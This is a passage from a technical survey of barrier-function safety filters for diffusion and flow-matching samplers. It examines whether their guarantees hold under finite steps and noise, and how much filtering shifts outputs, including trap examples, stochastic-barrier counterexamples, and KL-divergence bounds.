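| Fixed gain, α = 5 | −0.33 | never | 20 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Fixed gain with margin 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.74 | 20.5 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
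| Rising gain 2/(1 − s), or polynomial tube with p = 2 | −1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Fractional power, ρ = 0.5, ε = 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear tube | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential tube, λ = 3 | −0.73 | 1 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 0.85 |

The linear tube has the smallest peak, which matters if the designer caps the correction. In their control paper, Gadginmath and colleagues work out how fast a tube can shrink under such a cap. They define σ(x), separate from the σ(s) above, as the fastest rate at which the permitted controls can raise h at x. The shortest feasible deadline for a linear schedule is r₀/σ_min, where r₀ is the initial violation and σ_min is the lowest value of σ(x) anywhere in the tube.

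In the paper's example, a car travels at 24 metres per second, 30 metres behind another that travels at 20. A safe gap is 1.8 seconds of travel, or 43.2 metres, so the initial violation is 13.2 metres. With gentle braking, the car can raise h by only 0.70 per second at the worst moment, so the shortest feasible deadline is 18.8 seconds. With a deadline 5 per cent longer, the simulated car restored the safe gap on time.

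A sampler's deadline is always s = 1, so the same result sets a minimum size for the cap. In the example, the linear tube needs a cap of at least 4 and the exponential one at least 12.6. If the drift pushed the sample away from the safe set at a speed of 3, both figures would rise by 3. For a real sampler, σ_min depends on the trained network's drift throughout the tube, which nobody can compute in advance, so the software has to check feasibility during sampling. According to the control paper, a correction within the cap may also lead to a later state where no permitted correction works.

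In a tube, a low gain α can make the filter push a sample that is already safe, because it lets the sample's margin inside the tube's edge shrink only slowly. Gadginmath and colleagues use α = 0.5 with a linear schedule in their sampling experiments. Suppose the model has already brought the example's sample to h = 0 by s = 0.5, where r = 2. The condition then requires h to rise at a rate of at least 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, so the filter pushes the sample further inward. With α = 5 the required rate is −6, and the filter leaves the sample alone. If h has a maximum, the program may have no solution there, because the gradient is zero and h can't rise further.

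A designer can also end the schedule slightly below zero, so the tube finishes inside the safe set. The control paper does this for a simulated vehicle, with a planned final margin of 0.125. The vehicle ended at h = 0.121, just short of the margin but still safe.

All four designs still need the program to have a solution at every step, so any of them can fail when a gradient is zero or conditions conflict.

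### Waypoints that get stuck

A path can satisfy every barrier condition and still be useless to a robot. Suppose the model, without the filter, would draw a straight path through a circular obstacle of radius 1, with waypoints 0.1 apart. If the path goes exactly through the centre, the filter pushes the waypoints in the left half to the left edge and those in the right half to the right edge. Every waypoint except the one at the centre ends up safe, but the path has a gap of 2 across the middle of the obstacle.

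A small offset doesn't solve the problem. If the path runs 0.1 above the centre, the filter pushes the waypoint at (0, 0.1) to (0, 1) and its left-hand neighbour at (−0.1, 0.1) to about (−0.71, 0.71). This increases the distance between them from 0.1 to 0.77. The model's drift can pull the neighbours back together along the edge, but only if enough sampling time remains.

Xiao and colleagues count such a gap as a local trap when it exceeds a chosen threshold and the next waypoint lies exactly on the boundary, h = 0. Yang and colleagues drop the boundary requirement because strong early corrections can also break a path at waypoints that end up away from any obstacle. Their definition counts more failures, so trap rates under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

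Under the robust-safe method, a waypoint that is outside an obstacle can never enter it again. This invariance makes the filter safe, but it may also cause a waypoint to stall at the obstacle's edge if its place in the finished path is on the far side.

Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust-safe version when all obstacles are convex and any overlapping obstacles together form a convex shape, because they expect no traps in that case. The circle above is convex and still breaks the path, so these conditions are not enough to keep the path intact.

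### Letting waypoints cross first

Both remedies in *SafeDiffuser* let waypoints pass through obstacles early in sampling. The relaxed-safe remedy does this by adding slack to the safety condition, and the preprint's maze runs then used 50 extra steps to enforce the hard condition. The 2025 version ends the slack earlier and enforces the hard condition in the remaining steps, with a margin γ large enough to reach the safe set in the time left.

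The later the slack ends, the larger the corrections have to be. If the example's sample is still at −4 when the slack ends at s = 0.9, a gain of 5 would need a margin of 6.2. Raising the gain to 50 reduces the required margin to 0.028, but the correction then starts at about 200, ten times its peak when the same fixed-gain rule begins at s = 0.

The time-varying version lets waypoints cross an obstacle only if the boundary starts looser than the starting violation requires. In the control paper's tube, r₀ is the larger of the initial violation and zero, so a waypoint that starts outside an obstacle gets no relaxation and can't cross it. For a circle with h = ‖x‖² − 1, the lowest value of h is −1, so with r = 2(1 − s) for every waypoint, the whole obstacle lies inside the tube until s = 0.5, and waypoints can pass through it. The *SafeDiffuser* theorem permits this extra room, and so does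 the tube that Gadginmath and colleagues define for samplers, although their experiments add only 0.1 to the starting violation.

In Xiao and colleagues' maze tests, both remedies still left a trapped waypoint in 36 to 48 per cent of runs, down from 100 per cent, although the paper lists both as free of local traps.

*SafeFlowMatcher* separates generation from correction completely. Its unfiltered prediction phase usually takes a single Euler step in the maze. In the correction phase, the clock returns to s = 0 and the candidate becomes the starting sample. The filter then applies the fractional-power condition, while the model's drift continues in a modified form:

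ṽ = a(1 − s) v

with a a positive constant. In flow matching with straight training lines, v equals (x̂ − x)/(1 − s), where x̂ is the network's estimate of the finished path. The factor 1 − s cancels the denominator, so ṽ = a(x̂ − x), a steady pull toward that estimate. Without this factor, even a small difference between x̂ and x produces a large drift near s = 1, and Yang and colleagues found that parts of the path became distorted late in the correction.

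They also prove that the pull reduces the prediction error, with a term that decays as e^(−as). The result assumes the errors are symmetric around zero, which they checked on 1,000 maze paths. It includes a constant of unspecified size, so it gives a rate but no limit on the final error. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this result.

The waypoints enter the correction phase already in order along a route, so neighbours usually need similar corrections and fewer gaps open between them. The violations also tend to be smaller, so the waypoints reach the safe set sooner. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 8, a waypoint at h = −0.04 arrives in 0.05 units of time, compared with 0.5 for one at h = −4. The designer can therefore use a much smaller ε.

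The quality of the result depends on the candidate. At s = 0 the noise carries no information about which training path it belongs to, so a single prediction step with a perfectly trained network produces the average of all training paths with the given start and goal. This average is adequate when the training paths are similar, but if half of them go left around a wall and half go right, it may go through the wall. When Yang and colleagues planned how a robot arm should stack blocks, one prediction step followed by 999 correction steps produced a failed plan, while 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps produced a complete and safe one.

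## Do the guarantees survive finite steps and random noise?

Most arguments for these designs treat sampling as continuous motion, in which the filter can adjust its correction at every instant. In practice, the filter adjusts it only once per step, and a diffusion sampler also adds random noise at each step. Gadginmath and colleagues prove a theorem about such steps directly, but their code enforces a different condition from the one the theorem assumes.

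### The theorem

Write h̃ for h + r, the barrier function plus the relaxation, so that a sample is in the constricting tube when h̃ ≥ 0. The theorem assumes that αΔs is at most 1 and that every step satisfies

h̃(next) ≥ (1 − αΔs) h̃(now)

The proof is a short induction:

1. The relaxation starts at least as large as the initial violation, so h̃ ≥ 0 at s = 0.
2. If h̃ ≥ 0 at one step, the right-hand side is a product of two numbers that are not negative, so h̃ ≥ 0 at the next step too.
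3. At s = 1 the relaxation is zero, so h̃ = h and the finished sample satisfies h ≥ 0.

The proof does not depend on the network, the shape of the safe set or the distribution of the noise, so the result holds for every sequence of random draws, not just on average. The limit on αΔs is necessary. With α = 30 and Δs = 0.1, the factor is −2, so a sample at h̃ = 0.3 could move to −0.6.

### What the code enforces

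The exact condition is hard to enforce because the correction u appears inside h̃(next), which is usually nonlinear in u. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that minimising control effort under a discrete-time condition like this is generally nonconvex, so the fast, reliable methods for quadratic programs don't apply. Gadginmath and colleagues replace h̃(next) with a first-order estimate, the current value plus the gradient times the step, which makes the condition linear in u again.

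The estimate misses the curvature of the boundary, so a sample can leave the safe set even when the linear condition holds. Suppose a sample must stay inside the unit disc, so h = 1 − ‖x‖². It is on the boundary at x = (1, 0), the drift is v = (0, 1), and the step length is 0.1. The gradient is (−2, 0), so ∇h · v = 0. The linear condition requires at least −αh, which is also zero, so the filter makes no correction. The sample moves along the tangent to (1, 0.1), which is outside the disc because h = 1 − 1.01 = −0.01.

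The error in the estimate is approximately ½ Δxᵀ∇²h Δx, where Δx is the movement in the step and ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives of h. For the disc, the error is exactly −‖Δx‖². Without noise, the movement is proportional to the step length, so the error in one step is of order Δs². Taking ten times as many steps makes each error a hundred times smaller and the total about ten times smaller.

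If the drift in the example stays at right angles to the radius with speed 1, then with α = 0.5 the sample ends at h = −0.080 in a 10-step run and −0.0079 in a 100-step run. A higher gain also helps because it pulls the sample back faster. With α = 5, the 10-step run ends at −0.020.

With noise, each step moves the sample by order √Δs and has an error of order Δs. There are 1/Δs steps, so the total error may not shrink as the steps get finer. Gadginmath and colleagues give both error orders and say they have no uniform bound on the accumulated violation, because the violation depends on the trained network. They expect the gain and the initial margin to absorb the error in practice.

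They also measured the error when generating bedroom pictures that had to contain a given window, using 200 sampling steps. The largest gap between the predicted and actual barrier value in any step was 5.81 for an exponential schedule with λ = 3, 7.42 for a linear schedule, 10.04 for an exponential schedule with λ = 1.5, and 22.69 for a polynomial schedule with p = 3. The tolerance was 0.005 per pixel. An error early in sampling may do no harm, but they don't report the error in the last few steps, where it matters most.

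They attribute the polynomial schedule's large error to late tightening, but the schedule tightens early, at nearly the same initial rate as the exponential one with λ = 3. Each figure comes from a single starting noise, so the ranking may not be reliable.

The printed settings raise a separate problem. When the starting noise violates the specification, the relaxation is chosen so that h̃ begins at a small positive value c. Applying the exact condition at all K steps then gives

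h(finished sample) ≥ (1 − αΔs)ᴷ c

which is about 0.61c when α = 0.5. In the window experiment c is 0.01, so each pixel's barrier function would have to reach 0.0061, but it can't exceed its tolerance of 0.005. In a test on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion, the required value is 0.061 and the maximum is 0.001. With these settings, no filter could meet the theorem's assumption at every step. The outputs can still be safe, because safety only requires h ≥ 0, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

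In a third test, on the colour of the lower part of the picture, the relaxation as printed ends at c instead of zero, which may be a misprint. If the printed value is correct, the exact condition would ensure only h ≥ −0.39c.

### Closing the gap

One remedy is to add a margin to the linear condition. If the second derivatives of h are at most L in size along any direction and the sample moves at most ℓ in a step, the linear estimate is wrong by at most ½Lℓ², so a margin of that size guarantees the exact condition. For the disc, L = 2, so ℓ = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.01. The sample still lands just outside, at h = −0.000025, because the correction makes the movement slightly longer than 0.1. With ℓ = 0.101, it lands at about h = +0.0002.

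A better remedy, used by Huang and colleagues, is to compute where the uncorrected step would land and linearise the condition at that point. The only remaining error comes from the correction, which is usually much shorter than the step. In the disc example, the uncorrected step lands at h = −0.01, and one correction raises h to −0.000025. Repeating the correction leaves a violation of less than a billionth. Each repeat requires evaluating h and its gradient again, but not running the network.

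If h is the signed distance to the boundary, even one correction is exact, because outside the safe set h rises by exactly the distance the sample moves toward the nearest safe point. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that their sampler ends in the safe set after any number of steps, including one. They require h(next) ≥ −r(next), which is the tube condition with αΔs = 1.

Their proof assumes that h is the exact signed distance and is differentiable wherever the filter makes a correction. They point out that the common shortcut of taking the smallest distance over several obstacles can break the first assumption when obstacles overlap. For example, the earlier pair of overlapping obstacles has radius 1 and centres at (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8). If the last step would land at (0, 0.1), the smallest signed distance is −0.3, from the upper obstacle, so the filter moves the sample down by 0.3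 to (0, −0.2). This point is on the edge of the upper obstacle but 0.4 deep in the lower one. The shortest way out of both obstacles was to the side, a distance of 0.61.

When the signed distance is approximate, the method adds a margin that grows during sampling to a value ē. The result is safe if ē is at least as large as the error in the computed barrier value plus any error left by the optimisation software. The designer therefore has to know a bound on the total error, which is easier for a measured obstacle than for a distance function learned by a network.

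They also tested earlier filters with only one correction step. On a maze with two added obstacles, the average violation was 0.71 for the filter of Xiao and colleagues, 0.05 for *SafeFlowMatcher* and 0.57 for SAD-Flower, a filter that some of Huang's team had developed earlier. With their usual number of steps, all three had a violation of 0.00, but planning took between 15 and 36 seconds. The new method had a violation of 0.00 with one correction and took 0.06 seconds. The earlier filters were not designed for single corrections, so the test shows only that their guarantees depend on small steps.

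The designs with a changing gain also behave differently when the steps are finite. *Safe Flow Matching* uses a gain that becomes infinite at s = 1, but a computer last evaluates it one step earlier. If the gain is 1/(1 − s), the barrier function is linear in x, and there is no drift, each step multiplies the violation by 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of steps left. The last step therefore removes the violation completely with a finite gain, although a curved barrier function would still leave an error.

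With finite steps, the fractional-power rule in *SafeFlowMatcher* can let a sample just inside the boundary leave the safe set again. With ρ = 0.5, ε = 8, no margin and steps of 0.01, the condition lets h fall by 0.08√h in one step. When h is below 0.0064, this drop is larger than h, so the drift can carry the sample outside by up to 0.0016. A margin δ of at least 0.0016 prevents this when h is linear.

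With any filter, a final check of h on the finished sample catches any remaining violation, and the user can discard that sample and draw again. If the filter fails 1 per cent of the time, this takes 1.01 draws on average. The claim that no released output violates h ≥ 0 then depends only on the code that evaluates h. A robot that must act within a tenth of a second also needs a fallback, such as stopping, in case it runs out of time to draw again.

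The check needs a small allowance for rounding. Xiao and colleagues' maze tests show violations of −2.384 × 10⁻⁷ and −4.768 × 10⁻⁷. To the precision given, these are −2⁻²² and −2⁻²¹, as one would expect from rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. A method that simply clips the path to the allowed region left a violation of −1.192 × 10⁻⁷, or −2⁻²³.

### Why noise broke an earlier theorem

Control engineers had already tried to extend barrier functions to machines subject to random disturbances. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, proposed a condition that, for a sampler with noise strength g, reads

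∇h · (v + u) + ½g² tr(∇²h) ≥ −h whenever h > 0

The trace tr(∇²h) is the sum of the second derivatives of h in each coordinate, and the term containing it is the average effect of the noise on a curved h. For the disc, this term is −2g², which is negative because random sideways movement carries the sample outward on average. The linear condition that Gadginmath and colleagues enforce omits this term.

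Clark's theorem stated that a system that meets the condition and starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that this is false. Its counterexample is pure noise, dx = dw, with h = x. The drift and the second derivative of h are zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which is true for every positive x. But a Wiener process that starts at zero has a 50 per cent chance of being negative at any later time. Even if it starts at x = 1, it has a 32 per cent chance of crossing zero by s = 1.

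The condition limits only the average rate at which h falls. Without noise, this is also the actual rate, so a zero rate at the boundary is enough to stop the sample from crossing it. With noise, the sample can cross even when the average rate is zero.

The proof wrongly used induction over the successive times at which h crosses a chosen level. This works only if the intervals between crossings eventually cover all of time. Once a Wiener process reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction never advances beyond the first.

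*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) had already pointed out that the theorem contradicted another published result, and gave a similar example with a controller. It explained that a system starting in a safe set generally stays there with probability 1 only if the noise vanishes at the set's boundary or the control grows without limit there.

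So and colleagues repaired the condition. Let μ be the average rate of change of h, including the curvature term, and let σ be the strength of the noise in h. The new condition is

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² a(h)

where a is any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. For dx = u ds + dw with h = x and a(h) = h, this requires u ≥ 1/x − x³. No push is needed at x = 1, but the sample needs a push of about 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01.

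An unlimited push is sufficient only if it grows fast enough near the boundary. The pushes that So and colleagues consider have the form μ/σ² = γh⁻ᵖ. If p is below 1 and the noise doesn't fade, the sample can still reach the boundary. If p = 1 and γ is at least ½, or if p is above 1, it never does. The borderline case, p = 1 and γ = ½, corresponds to a particle moving at random in a plane. The particle's distance h from its starting point behaves like a one-dimensional process with a push of 1/(2h), and the particle never returns exactly to that point.

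*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) has since adopted the repaired condition. *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion* (Wang, Teter and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for whether any controller that knows only the state can keep a given noisy system in a bounded set. The test computes the probability that the uncontrolled system would stay inside, then takes the gradient of its logarithm. Safety with probability 1 is possible exactly when the controls can produce the resulting push. Close to a flat wall, the probability of staying inside is proportional to the distance x from the wall, so the gradient of its logarithm is 1/x, which matches the 1/h growth in the repaired condition.

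Other researchers accept a chance of failure instead. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, give a lower bound on the probability that a system meeting a condition like Clark's stays safe for a fixed time. The bound can be weak. If h is at most 1 and starts at 0.5, with a gain of 1, the lower bound for one unit of time is only 18 per cent. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) also uses finite-time probabilities, because safety with probability 1 is so hard to ensure.

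For systems that move in steps, *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires each step to meet the barrier condition with a set probability. If that probability is 99.9 per cent, a run of 100 steps succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. According to the paper, direct verification is impractical, partly because the distribution of the disturbance is often unknown. In a sampler, that distribution is known because the designer chose it.

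### Drawing the noise before choosing the correction

The repaired condition doesn't guarantee safety with finite steps either. Suppose h = x, g = 1, the sample is at x = 0.1 and the step length is 0.01. The required push of 10 moves the sample to 0.2 on average, but the random jump has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sample has a 2.3 per cent chance of landing below zero. A larger push reduces this chance but never removes it, because a Gaussian jump can be arbitrarily large.

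A filter avoids this if it chooses the correction after the sampler draws the noise. If the draw would take the sample from 0.1 to −0.1, the filter adds 0.1 and the sample lands on the boundary at 0. No draw can cause a violation as long as a valid correction exists and its size has no cap. The algorithm of Xiao and colleagues also samples the noisy step first and then solves the quadratic program.

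The sampler's filter in effect edits the random draw, so the noise added to the sample is no longer Gaussian. A robot's controller can't adjust a gust of wind this way, because the gust isn't known in advance.

Gadginmath and colleagues cite the work of So and colleagues as showing that a correction based on the sample alone cannot ensure safety with probability 1. This is correct for a real sampler that takes finite steps with Gaussian noise. It does not hold in continuous time, where the repaired condition ensures safety with probability 1 if the push is unlimited.

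*SafeDiffuser* treats noise less carefully. It defines the sample's velocity as the limit of its movement divided by the step length Δs. If each step adds noise proportional to √Δs, this ratio grows like 1/√Δs as the steps shrink, so the limit doesn't exist. The proof then applies Nagumo's theorem, which concerns paths that have a velocity. This objection doesn't apply to samplers without noise.

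Giving the filter the noise also has a drawback when the gain is low, because it pushes samples further from the boundary than the designer intended. The exact condition lets h̃ fall by at most αΔs h̃ in one step. With h̃ = x = 1, g = 1, α = 0.5 and 100 steps of 0.01, the permitted fall is 0.005, but a typical random jump is 0.1. The filter therefore cancels most of nearly every outward jump, in about 48 per cent of steps, and leaves inward jumps alone, even though the boundary is ten standard deviations away. Over the whole run, this moves the sample inward by about 3 on average, or by about 7 with 400 shorter steps. The extra distance may help to hide linearisation errors.

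Setting α = 1/Δs solves this problem. The theorem permits it, and the condition then requires only that the next point be in the tube, so the filter does not correct a distant sample. It also lowers the minimum final value in the window and Lorenz tests to zero, which their barrier functions can reach. However, corrected samples now land exactly on the edge of the tube, so an error in the linear estimate can put them outside it. This setting therefore works best when the filter evaluates h after the uncorrected step, as Huang and colleagues do.

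### What "100 per cent satisfaction" supports

Gadginmath and colleagues report 100 per cent constraint satisfaction in all their experiments. The code doesn't meet the theorem's assumption exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result. It is experimental evidence, and its strength depends on the number of trials.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the data don't rule out at the usual 95 per cent level:

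p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A filter that fails 3 per cent of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 trials in a row.

The robot experiment had 100 episodes without a violation, so its upper bound is about 3 per cent. For images, the researchers generated 500 samples per schedule to measure quality and diversity, but they give no separate count of violations. If they checked all 500 and found none, the bound is 0.6 per cent. The 20 trials that Huang and colleagues ran on a real robot arm give a bound of 14 per cent. Showing by testing alone that a filter fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

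The trials must also be independent and resemble the filter's actual use. An image with 3,500 constrained pixels counts as one trial, not 3,500, because the same sampling run produces all of them. It is also safest to count a robot's whole episode as one trial, even if the robot makes many plans during it. Tests with random starting noise reveal little about how the filter performs against a user who searches for inputs that make it fail. A reported violation of 0.00 could also be a rounded value as large as 0.005.

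### The guarantees compared

| Claimed guarantee | Main assumptions | Does the implementation meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, fixed gain (2023): safe "with almost probability 1" | Continuous motion with a velocity; enough random jumps near the end | Only approximately. Steps are finite, noisy paths have no velocity, and the noise usually fades |
| Xiao and colleagues, moving boundary: safe at s = 1 | Continuous motion; a solution at every moment | Only approximately. The reported violations are the size of rounding errors |
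| *Safe Flow Matching*: safe at s = 1 | A gain with an infinite integral; a solution at every moment | Not literally, but the last step can remove the violation when h is linear |
| *SafeFlowMatcher*: safe after a finite time | Continuous motion; enough strength for the time available; no slack at the end | The published maze settings don't ensure arrival in time |
| Gadginmath and colleagues: safe for every noise draw | The exact next-step condition; αΔs ≤ 1; a relaxation that ends at zero | No. The code uses a linear estimate, and two experiments have settings that rule out the exact condition |
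| Huang and colleagues: safe after any number of steps | An exact signed distance, differentiable at each corrected point | Yes for separate round obstacles, apart from ties and rounding. Overlapping obstacles need the distance to their combined shape |
| Jang and colleagues: safe at every executed step | A solution within the robot's control limits at every step | Unknown. They don't establish that one always exists |
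| Clark: safe with probability 1 despite noise | An average-rate condition on h | The theorem is false |
| So and colleagues: safe with probability 1 despite noise | Continuous time; a push that grows fast enough near the boundary | Not with finite Gaussian steps, unless the filter knows the noise first |
| Exact check of the finished sample | Correct code for h; permission to reject an output | Yes, if the designer adds the check and a fallback |

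## How much does filtering change the outputs, and when should it act?

A guarantee that every output is safe doesn't limit how much the filter changes the outputs. A filter that replaced every picture with the same safe picture would satisfy this guarantee. To judge a filter, we also need to measure how much it changes the outputs and compare that with the smallest change that safety requires.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's own distribution of outputs and r is the distribution after filtering, it is

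KL(r‖p) = average of log(r(x)/p(x)) over outputs x drawn from r

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as r puts more probability on outputs that are rare under p. It is infinite if r gives positive probability to a set of outputs that has probability zero under p.

### The smallest possible change

Suppose we draw outputs from the unfiltered model and throw away the unsafe ones. What remains follows the conditioned distribution, which equals p(x)/P(safe) on the safe set and zero elsewhere, where P(safe) is the chance that an unfiltered output is safe. For any distribution r confined to the safe set,

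KL(r‖p) = −log P(safe) + KL(r‖p conditioned on safety)

This holds because p is P(safe) times the conditioned distribution on the safe set, so the logarithm splits into two parts. The last term is never negative and is zero only when r is the conditioned distribution, so no other safe distribution is as close to the model. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, gives a proof for a finite set of responses, and the same steps work for continuous outputs.

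If 90 per cent of unfiltered outputs are safe, the minimum is −log 0.9, or 0.105. It rises to 0.69 when half are safe and to 4.6 when 1 per cent are.

Drawing outputs and discarding the unsafe ones reaches this minimum exactly, but Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, point out that it takes about 1/P(safe) runs per accepted output. A filter needs only one run, but it generally produces a different distribution because it repairs an unsafe output instead of drawing a new one. Suppose a model produces output A 50 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and the unsafe C 10 per cent. Discarding C leaves A and B in the ratio 5 to 4. A filter that turns every C into its nearest safe neighbour, B, produces A and B equally often. Its divergence is 0.112, which is close to the minimum, but other filters can have a much larger divergence.

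There is a correction that produces the conditioned distribution when the sampler adds noise:

u = g² ∇ log P(safe | x, s)

Here P(safe | x, s) is the chance that the unfiltered sampler, continuing from x at time s, ends with a safe output. Guo and colleagues train networks to estimate this probability. A barrier filter uses the current value of h instead, so it may push a sample that the model would have brought into the safe set anyway.

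### A bound that favours early corrections

Gadginmath and colleagues offer a theorem on how far their filter can shift the outputs. With sampling time running from noise to output, it is

KL(filtered‖unfiltered) ≤ ½ E[ Σₖ ‖uₖ‖² Δs / g(sₖ)² ]

where E is the average over filtered runs. The argument treats each sampling step as a draw from a Gaussian with variance g²Δs in every coordinate. A correction u moves the centre of that Gaussian by uΔs. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which here is ‖u‖²Δs/(2g²). Adding up the steps gives the divergence between whole sampling paths, and the finished outputs can't diverge more than the paths do.

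Diffusion samplers usually add the most noise early. A correction made when the noise scale g is 2 contributes a quarter as much to the bound as the same correction when g is 1, so the researchers conclude that early corrections add little to the bound. They use this to justify a tube that tightens while the noise is still high. Making the smallest correction at each step minimises that step's term in the bound, but they acknowledge that it may not minimise the total.

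A smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change, even where the bound is valid. In a sampler with no drift that starts from a fixed point, with g² = 2(1 − s) and 200 steps, a constant correction of 1 gives a bound of 1.47, while a correction of 2(1 − s), which acts mostly early, gives 0.50. Yet both corrections produce the same output distribution, a Gaussian whose centre has moved by 1, and the true divergence is 0.50 in both cases. Without drift, the timing of the correction makes no difference to the output, so any real advantage of acting early has to come from how the trained network responds to the correction in later steps.

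### Why the proof fails

The objection in this subsection is an original analysis, not a published result. The filter can guarantee safety because it chooses u after the sampler draws the noise. To account for this, the proof of the bound holds the noise fixed at each step and then compares two Gaussians. But once the noise is fixed, each step lands on a single point, and the divergence between distributions concentrated at two different points is infinite.

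The argument still fails if the noise is left random, because the filtered step is then no longer a shifted Gaussian. Given the current sample, the linear condition restricts the next sample to one side of a plane. When a draw would land on the wrong side, the smallest correction moves it onto the plane. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so this happens with positive probability whenever g is positive and the gradient isn't zero. The divergence between the filtered and unfiltered paths is therefore infinite, since an unfiltered step has zero probability of landing exactly on the plane.

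A clipped Gaussian shows the problem in one dimension. Suppose sampling is a single step from x = 0 with no drift and g = Δs = α = 1, and the safe set is x ≥ −1.28. The unfiltered output is a standard Gaussian, which is safe 90 per cent of the time. The filter leaves the safe outputs alone and moves the other 10 per cent to exactly −1.28. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.020 on the divergence, but any safe distribution has a divergence of at least 0.105 from the unfiltered one, and the true value here is infinite.

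In a longer run, the finished outputs may still have a finite divergence. The plane's position depends on where the sample was before the step, so averaging over many earlier positions can spread the corrected samples into a smooth distribution. This doesn't happen if h is linear and α = 1/Δs, because every sample corrected in the last step then lands on the boundary. The bound may hold for some samplers, but the proof doesn't establish it for any filter that uses the noise.

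A correction chosen before the noise is drawn satisfies the bound, because it only moves the centre of a Gaussian. But it can't guarantee safety when the steps are finite, so the designer has to choose between this bound and guaranteed safety.

Flow matching adds no noise, so g is zero and the bound is infinite, as Gadginmath and colleagues point out. The divergence itself can still be finite. For example, a flow that adds 1 to every sample turns a standard Gaussian into a Gaussian centred at 1, and the divergence between them is 0.5. Gadginmath and colleagues therefore go too far when they add that the filtered and unfiltered outputs of two deterministic flows generally don't overlap in the sense the divergence requires.

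They suggest judging deterministic samplers by the total squared correction instead, which measures how far the filter moves samples. Filters look much better by this kind of measure. In the clipped example, the filter moves samples by 0.047 on average, while turning the original distribution into the conditioned one requires an average movement of at least 0.195. The clipped distribution is therefore closest to the original in distance, although the conditioned one is closest in likelihood. A pile-up at the edge of the tolerance probably does no harm in a picture whose pixels may differ slightly from a target colour, but for robot paths it means that many plans run right along the edge of an obstacle.

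### The schedule study

Nobody can compute the KL divergence for a real image model, so researchers compare samples. In their window experiment, Gadginmath and colleagues compared 500 bedroom pictures from each of the four schedules with 500 unfiltered ones. They painted over the window region in every picture before most measurements so the scores would reflect the rest of the room.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of pictures are, using the mean and covariance of features from an image-recognition network. Lower is better, and the four schedules scored between 47.09 and 47.22. The Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set, fell by about 10 per cent with the filter, from 7.35 to between 6.62 and 6.66.

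An FID of 47 is hard to interpret without a comparison between two unfiltered sets, which the study doesn't include. The standard version of the score uses 2,048 features, and 500 pictures are too few to estimate their covariance well, so even two sets from the same model would score well above zero. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) provides a rough reference point. Jaiswal and Farooque drew small images from a diffusion model and kept only those that met a requirement, which samples the conditioned distribution exactly. With 1,000 accepted images, the FID against real images was 48.4 for one requirement and 42.4 for another. These scores partly reflect the model's own imperfections, but they don't include any effect from a filter.

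The study's other score, the Kernel Inception Distance, is more informative because its estimator is unbiased, so it should average zero for two sets from the same distribution. The filtered sets scored between 0.0101 and 0.0104, with a stated error of 0.0019, so the filter measurably changed the rest of the room.

We should expect filtering to change the outputs somewhat. A room with this particular window is likely to have certain walls and lighting, so even the conditioned distribution would differ from the full range of bedrooms and would probably be less diverse. The researchers make a similar point about diversity. Ideally, we would compare the filtered pictures with unfiltered ones that happen to contain the window, but pictures that match all 3,500 pixels by chance are too rare to collect.

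The scores hardly differed between schedules, so the researchers concluded that the choice of schedule doesn't affect quality. But every schedule they tested tightens early, even the polynomial one, and a schedule that tightens later might do worse.

### A theorem about a critical window

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, also argue for acting early, and for stopping early too. Their method pushes samples away from a collection of unsafe reference images:

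dx/ds = v(x, s) + β(s) ∇E(x)

E increases with distance from the reference images, and the designer sets the strength β(s) ≥ 0 in advance. The method is soft guidance because it never checks whether a push is needed or sufficient. The barrier function h appears only in the analysis.

The theorem makes two assumptions about samples within a distance δ of the boundary, measured by h:

- the push raises h, with ∇h · ∇E ≥ μ for some positive μ
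- the drift has little effect on h, with |∇h · v| ≤ L(s)|h|

It then gives a condition under which the sample has a safety margin of at least δ by a deadline s_c. For constant L, the condition is

e^(L s_c) h(x₀) + μ ∫ e^(L(s_c − s)) β(s) ds ≥ δ

where the integral runs from 0 to s_c. The exponential inside the integral is larger for smaller s, so a push counts for more the earlier it comes. With L = 5 and s_c = 0.4, a push at the start counts 7.4 times as much as one at the deadline. The researchers call the period up to the deadline the critical window and recommend no guidance after it.

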